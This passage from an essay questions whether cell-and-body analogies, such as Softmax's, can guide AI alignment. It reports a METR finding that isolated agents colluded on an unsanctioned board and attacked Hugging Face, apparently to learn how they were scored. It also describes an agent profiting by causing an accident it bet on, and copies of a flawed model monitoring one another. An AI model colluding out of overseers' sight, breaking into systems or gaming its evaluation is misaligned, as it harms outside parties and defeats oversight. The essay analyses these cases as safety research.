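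Bodies enforce alignment throughout life by killing cells. This contradicts Redondo's (2026) claim in *The Alignment Problem Is an Identity Problem* that nobody has to enforce alignment once parts truly become the whole, as cells do.

A larger goal isn't always a kinder one. Doctor and colleagues discuss Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who wants to prevent every being from awakening, so his concern extends as far as the Bodhisattva's. They reply that Māra only wants to keep things as they are, which requires less measuring and changing of the world than helping everyone would. This is doubtful, since stopping billions of people from changing anything would take constant surveillance, and Māra's goal would harm those people even if it took less.

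In the comments on *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a 2025 post by Chris Lakin that praises Softmax, one reader raised a similar worry. AI systems devoted to a greater whole might come to see humans as parasites on it, and the reader could find nothing by Softmax that addressed this. A defender of the approach argued that the alternatives are worse, because any fixed rules will eventually fail in a situation their authors didn't foresee, and a perfectly obedient AI will eventually carry out a bad order. These problems are real, but an AI's concern for the whole could also go wrong in an unforeseen situation, and an AI that didn't take orders would be harder to correct.

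### Negotiating with the parts

Kulveit wants a theory that can express what it means for an agent to be kind to the agents it is made of. He compares this to how people handle conflicting desires. Some run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of them, while Kulveit tries to get his to cooperate. An AI trained to be both helpful and harmless might also have parts that track each aim, and he wants to be able to say whether those parts settle their conflicts fairly.

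Lyons and colleagues think misalignment is always mutual. If you stop Alice's parties so that Bob can sleep, Bob's sleep now harms Alice. They suggest asking AI systems what they would need from people to cooperate, and using markets to get honest answers. But markets encourage honesty best when traders can't control what they are betting on. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents and pays $1 if AI agents cause a serious accident this month. An agent able to cause the accident could buy contracts and make 95 cents on each by causing it.

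Most of the practical advice still works without describing cells as having goals. A gardener can find out what a tomato plant needs without believing that the plant is bargaining. But without goal language, there is no longer any reason to treat the other party fairly once it has nothing left to offer. That reason depends on the parts having interests, so that someone can wrong them. A setpoint isn't enough, since switching off a thermostat doesn't wrong it, and even a cell with a literal goal might have no such interests. Bodies are also a strange model for negotiation, because they sacrifice cells whenever that helps the body survive.

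Kulveit follows Dennett in asking whether it is useful to model a group as an agent, so he doesn't rely on the literal reading. One commenter on his post used the game of matching pennies to show that a group can fail this test even when its members pass. One player wins if two coins match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players choose at random, each choice makes sense as an attempt to win, but no single aim explains what the pair does.

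### How AI agents differ from cells

A commenter on *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup* thought that Shear "got distracted by the beauty of multicellular structures" and that he assumed AI would work the same way. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Nearly all your cells descend from one fertilized egg and have almost the same genome, so their relatedness in Hamilton's formula is close to 1, and selection favors helping whenever the benefit is greater than the cost. A liver cell's descendants die with you, so its genes can reach the next generation only through your eggs or sperm. AI agents from competing companies don't share a fate in this way.

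Copies of a single AI model look more like cells, because they share everything the model learned in training. But this makes policing harder. A cancer mutation usually arises in one cell, and the surrounding immune cells don't carry the mutation. If training leaves a flaw in a model, every copy has it, including any copies assigned to watch the others, and shutting down one copy doesn't remove it from the rest. Monitoring with a different model should help, as long as that model doesn't have the same flaw.

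Softmax could reply that cooperation doesn't require shared genes, since its examples also include human organizations and trees connected by fungi. Lyons and colleagues could point to markets. Soybeans also cooperate with the bacteria in their roots, which turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around some of these bacteria with a mixture containing almost no nitrogen, so they couldn't supply the plant. These bacteria reproduced about half as much as the others, apparently because the plant reduced their oxygen supply. Soybeans and their bacteria may be a better model than a liver for AI systems from different developers. But the plant keeps the bacteria useful by penalizing those that don't supply nitrogen, so the example supports policing rather than shared goals.

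Animal bodies have also been evolving for more than 600 million years, and lineages whose cells cooperated badly died out. Doctor and colleagues answer that cells can work together without being selected for the task. They cite xenobots, clumps of frog skin cells that behave coherently although selection never shaped them. Xenobots show that cells can cooperate in new arrangements, but their cells got the ability to stick together and signal from frogs, which selection did shape. Softmax hopes that a learning process as powerful as evolution or culture can give AI agents a similar ability to cooperate. Failures in a simulation do little harm, but agents that cooperate there may still behave differently in the real world.

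Finally, bodies keep order partly by killing cells, which few people would want as a model for society. Softmax says that members of an organically aligned group keep their identities. Lyons and colleagues reject merging people's memories or erasing their identities, and say that an economy needs individuals who notice, for example, that a town has no good pizza place. They are right that people can cooperate without becoming like cells, but economies have plenty of fraud and pollution and need courts and police. Neither bodies nor economies show that a group can be as unified as a body while its members stay as free as people in an economy.

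### Trying the lessons on AI

Researchers can test all five lessons on AI without settling whether cells have goals. They can change an AI agent's situation, watch what it does and read its written reasoning, although that reasoning may be incomplete. METR, an independent evaluator, studied the behavior and reasoning of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In August 2026, it reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

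Those agents worked together at an outsider's expense. Softmax's central claim is that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with people are the kinds that stay aligned with one another. The attack shows that cooperation among agents isn't enough to align them with people. It doesn't refute Softmax's claim, because Softmax could say that the agents merely joined forces and had no concern for a greater whole.

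Softmax is testing its ideas in game-like simulations, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards. Lakin reports in *Alignment first, intelligence later* that the agents tend to find stable roles, but he gives no scores or comparison with agents trained in other ways. He also writes that teleology is "only woo if it can't be tested", and that comparison would be a good first test.

In 2018 Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind tested something close to policing and shared signals. They trained agents in a game where apples grew back only if the agents left some nearby. Agents rewarded only for their own score stripped the orchard. The researchers then made some agents lose points when others got ahead of them. Those agents learned to fine the ones that took too much, and the group did better. In another game, where agents had to clean a river before apples would grow,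 penalizing agents for being ahead of the others helped.

In 2024 Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues had groups of language models share resources such as a lake full of fish. Even the best model kept the resource from collapsing in fewer than 54 percent of runs. The groups did better when the researchers told the models how much everyone could take without shrinking the stock. This suggests that some groups fail because their members don't work out the consequences of their actions, and such groups may need better information more than larger goals. Today's models may need less help.

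Another experiment could distinguish sharing signals from enlarging goals. Researchers would train agents that receive signals of one another's losses, then cut the connection and put them in an unfamiliar game where they could still harm one another. If the agents were only responding to the signals, they should go back to taking whatever they can, as disconnected cells do on Levin's account. If they came to care about the group, they should hold back and try to find out how the others are doing. The game should also include players who never belonged to the group, to test whether the agents spare them too.
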